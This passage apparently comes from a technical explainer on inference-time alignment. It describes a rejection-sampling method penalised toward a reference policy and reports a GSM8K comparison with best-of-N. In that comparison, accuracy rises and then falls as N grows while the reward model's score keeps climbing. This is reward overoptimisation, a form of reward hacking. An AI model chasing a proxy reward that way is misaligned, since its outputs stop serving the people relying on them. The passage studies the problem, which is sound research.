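where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm estimates λ from one set of samples and then draws more, accepting each with a probability proportional to the second factor. The penalty weight β limits how far the policy can move from π_ref, so N only has to be large enough to carry out the sampling accurately. With a suitable β, the loss reaches the optimal order, and the number of samples needed is of order √C/ε, about 300 in the example.

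Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using several base models and an existing reward model. As N grew, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell, while the estimated reward kept rising. With InferenceTimePessimism, the estimated reward stopped rising beyond a certain point and accuracy did not fall, though performance still depended on the choice of β.
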